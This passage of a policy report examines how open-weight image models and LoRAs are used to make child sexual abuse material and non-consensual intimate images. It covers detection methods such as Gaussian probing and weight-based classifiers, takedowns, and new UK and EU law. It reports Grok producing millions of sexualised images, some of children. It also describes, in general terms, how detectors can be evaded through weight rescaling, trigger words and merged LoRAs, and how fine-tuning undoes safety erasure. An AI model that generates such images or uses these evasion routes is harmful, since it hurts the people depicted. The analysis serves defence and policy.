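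The count can't show that open models caused the rise, because a finished picture rarely reveals which model made it, and one person can make thousands with a single model. The total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports to them.

Hosted services can produce such material too, so keeping the weights private doesn't prevent abuse if the company running the service allows it. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, estimate that users asked Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, for 4.4 million images in the week after Musk shared a picture it had made of an undressed woman. They estimate that more than 3 million of these were sexualised, including at least 23,000 of children. These figures aren't comparable with the IWF's, because "sexualised" is a broader category than the illegal images that the IWF counts.

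### Licences and takedowns

A licence can forbid abuse or require a filter, as the licences for Black Forest Labs' most capable open models do. But the developer can't enforce it without knowing who broke it, and someone running a model offline leaves little evidence.

Sites that host models have more power, though users can move elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content without the consent of the people in it. The news site Transformer sent the company links to a number of these models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and Hugging Face removed only some of them.

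Still, takedowns can reduce the supply, because a fairly small group of people uploads most of it. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had posted the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, and one account had posted 975. Banning the busiest accounts would be much quicker than searching for individual files. Transformer found that a few users seemed to have moved much of the collection to Hugging Face, and that the company hadn't banned them.

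Civitai had already been much stricter about content involving children. Hawkins and colleagues report that the site blocked 400 attempts to upload models made for CSAM and removed another 5 to 10 such models a month. They found no models there for making photorealistic pictures of minors. People who make these models often share them in private, so their absence from a public site doesn't mean they are rare. But the contrast with the thousands of celebrity models suggests that hosts can enforce a rule when they make it a priority.

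Civitai also runs its own image generator, where it uses a form of concept erasure to prevent CSAM. Erasure is sensible there because the site controls the weights, so users can't fine-tune the edited model or restore the original.

### Testing a LoRA without making pictures

The usual way for a host to test an uploaded model is to prompt it and look at the result, but in the United States it is illegal to try to generate CSAM, even for a safety test. The uploader's description isn't much help either, since an abuser can lie.

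Researchers at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn proposed a way round this in *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise to a model with the LoRA attached. It uses no prompt and never turns the result into a picture. At each denoising step, the program records the activity in chosen layers of the network, then averages it:

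signature of the LoRA = average of the layer's activity over all noise samples and steps

A classifier learns to tell the signatures of harmful LoRAs from those of harmless ones. This works because a LoRA trained to produce a certain kind of picture tends to push the network's activity toward such pictures, even when the input is pure noise.

The team tested the method on LoRAs made to generate CSAM, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The team compared these with around 1,000 LoRAs from Civitai, some for adult pornography and some for ordinary subjects.

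| Base model | LoRAs made for CSAM | Detected | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | All | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | All | 4.21% |

WebWire's July 2026 press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the method as 100% accurate at identifying these models. But the paper warns against expecting near-perfect detection in real use. With only 18 examples for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method could miss as many as 15% of such LoRAs and still have a 5% chance of catching all 18.

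False alarms matter more on a large site. Suppose a host receives 100,000 LoRAs for FLUX, of which 100 were made for CSAM. At the rate in the table, the method would flag all 100 along with about 4,200 harmless ones. Only one flagged file in 43 would be a real case, and reviewers couldn't lawfully run the model to check. The method is therefore much better suited to choosing which uploads to investigate than to banning people automatically.

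Gaussian probing resists one way to evade detection, in which an uploader rescales a LoRA's weights to disguise how strongly it was trained. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this with LoRAs for adult content. They measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful file above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rescaling lowered the AUROC of a classifier that read the raw weights from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing stayed above 0.92.

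The bigger gap is that the method isn't designed to catch merged models, or abilities that appear only when someone combines several files, because it tries to determine what a single LoRA was trained on. A LoRA that reproduces a woman's face and one trained on consensual pornography may each look harmless, but together they can produce NCII.

The UK AI Security Institute went a step further and avoided running the model at all. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) start from an idealised LoRA that has learned a single subject. Its change to a weight matrix has the form

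ΔW = γ × w × aᵀ

Here a is the input direction the LoRA responds to, w is the direction in which it shifts the layer's output, and γ is its strength. If a is (1, 0), w is (0.6, 0.8) and γ is 2, then ΔW is [1.2, 0; 1.6, 0]. Doubling γ doubles every entry, but the first column still points along w and the second is still zero. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers the direction w from ΔW. Real LoRAs are more complicated, so the method takes the strongest such direction in each layer and gives them all to a classifier.

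Africa and colleagues trained harmless LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, teenagers and adults, without using any abusive models, and tested whether a classifier could identify the age group from a LoRA's weights. The AUROC was 0.993. The classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs of unrelated things such as birds and textures. When a LoRA showed its subject only in response to a secret trigger word, the AUROC fell to 0.83, although the classifier still recognised children well (0.96).

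Whether an image is CSAM depends on sexual content as well as age, and the institute hasn't shown that the classifier can detect a LoRA that combines children with sexual content. It also withheld two moderately effective ways of evading the method. The evidence is cleaner than that for Gaussian probing but less relevant to detecting LoRAs that generate CSAM.

*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, a 2026 University of Bristol study by Budd, Joshi and colleagues, proposes combining several kinds of evidence, including a model's parameters and the path its latents take during denoising. It describes the framework as promising and leaves controlled experiments to future work.

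### Criminal law and the EU ban

The UK's Crime and Policing Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). The Act creates an offence for AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The government's CSAM factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that before the Act it was a crime to possess the images but not to possess such a model. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the offence covers making, adapting, possessing and supplying these models, and that the Act also targets tools for making fake intimate images of adults.

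This fits how people share LoRAs. If police find a file that someone adapted to make CSAM, they no longer need to prove that the suspect made a particular picture. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, including ones that could produce CSAM with the right prompt. That's probably unavoidable, since a ban on every model that could be misused would cover most capable open models.

In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government acknowledged that developers couldn't check whether their models produced CSAM without risking prosecution, and announced a measure to allow such tests. Direct tests by authorised organisations would be a useful check on methods that infer a model's capabilities from its weights.

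The EU's ban, in force since 2 December 2026, is broader. The AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that make CSAM. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) adds that providers must have adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the EU market.

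This demand is clear for a hosted service, because a company that runs an image editor can add filters and a regulator can test whether they work. For open-weight models, much depends on what counts as "adequate". The ban will change little for these models if a filter that users can delete is enough. If a safeguard has to survive fine-tuning, developers would have to meet a standard that no published method has been shown to reach. The ban will probably have most effect on commercial undressing apps and the companies that host them, and much less on an anonymous uploader outside the EU.

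### Do safer models help while unsafe ones remain?

The case for releasing weights is strong. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, about 84% of variants were neither deepfake nor openly sexual models, though names can hide a model's purpose. Artists and small businesses can adapt an open model to their own style and keep their pictures private. Researchers also benefit. Almost all published evidence on how erasure fails comes from experiments on Stable Diffusion, most of which outsiders couldn't have run on a hosted service.

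Modified copies mainly harm people other than their users, most of them women, who never consented. If unsafe models will always be available, a developer might reasonably ask whether safety-tuning the next model helps these people.

One reason to think so is that users switch to newer models. Of 63,288 image LoRAs that Africa and colleagues collected from a large hosting site, 69% were for FLUX models, 19% for SDXL and only 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Deepfake makers also switched quickly, as the FLUX download figures show. They evidently care about quality, so the safety of the best open model affects what they can do. And because old LoRAs don't fit a new architecture, each new generation of models gives developers another chance to make abuse harder.

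But users don't always switch to safer models. Many stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because they disliked its filtered successors. A safer model also has to compete with others released at the same time, and Black Forest Labs' tests suggest that several rivals to FLUX.2 are far less safe. Even if everyone adopted the safest model, the evidence on relearning suggests that a short round of fine-tuning could undo much of its protection. Makers of deepfakes produced more than 1,000 variants of FLUX in only five months.

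A better-tuned model helps against someone set on making abusive images only if it is clearly better than the unsafe alternatives and hard to retrain. There is good evidence that quality attracts these users, but very little evidence that any capable open model is hard to retrain.

The benefit is clearer for people who use whatever tool is easiest to find. Developers of image-editing Spaces often use a popular model without changing its settings, and almost none of the Spaces in the AI Forensics audit had added a filter. In such an app, only the model's own tuning can block a request to undress a stranger. A user whose request is refused could look for another Space or learn to run a model at home, but some won't bother.
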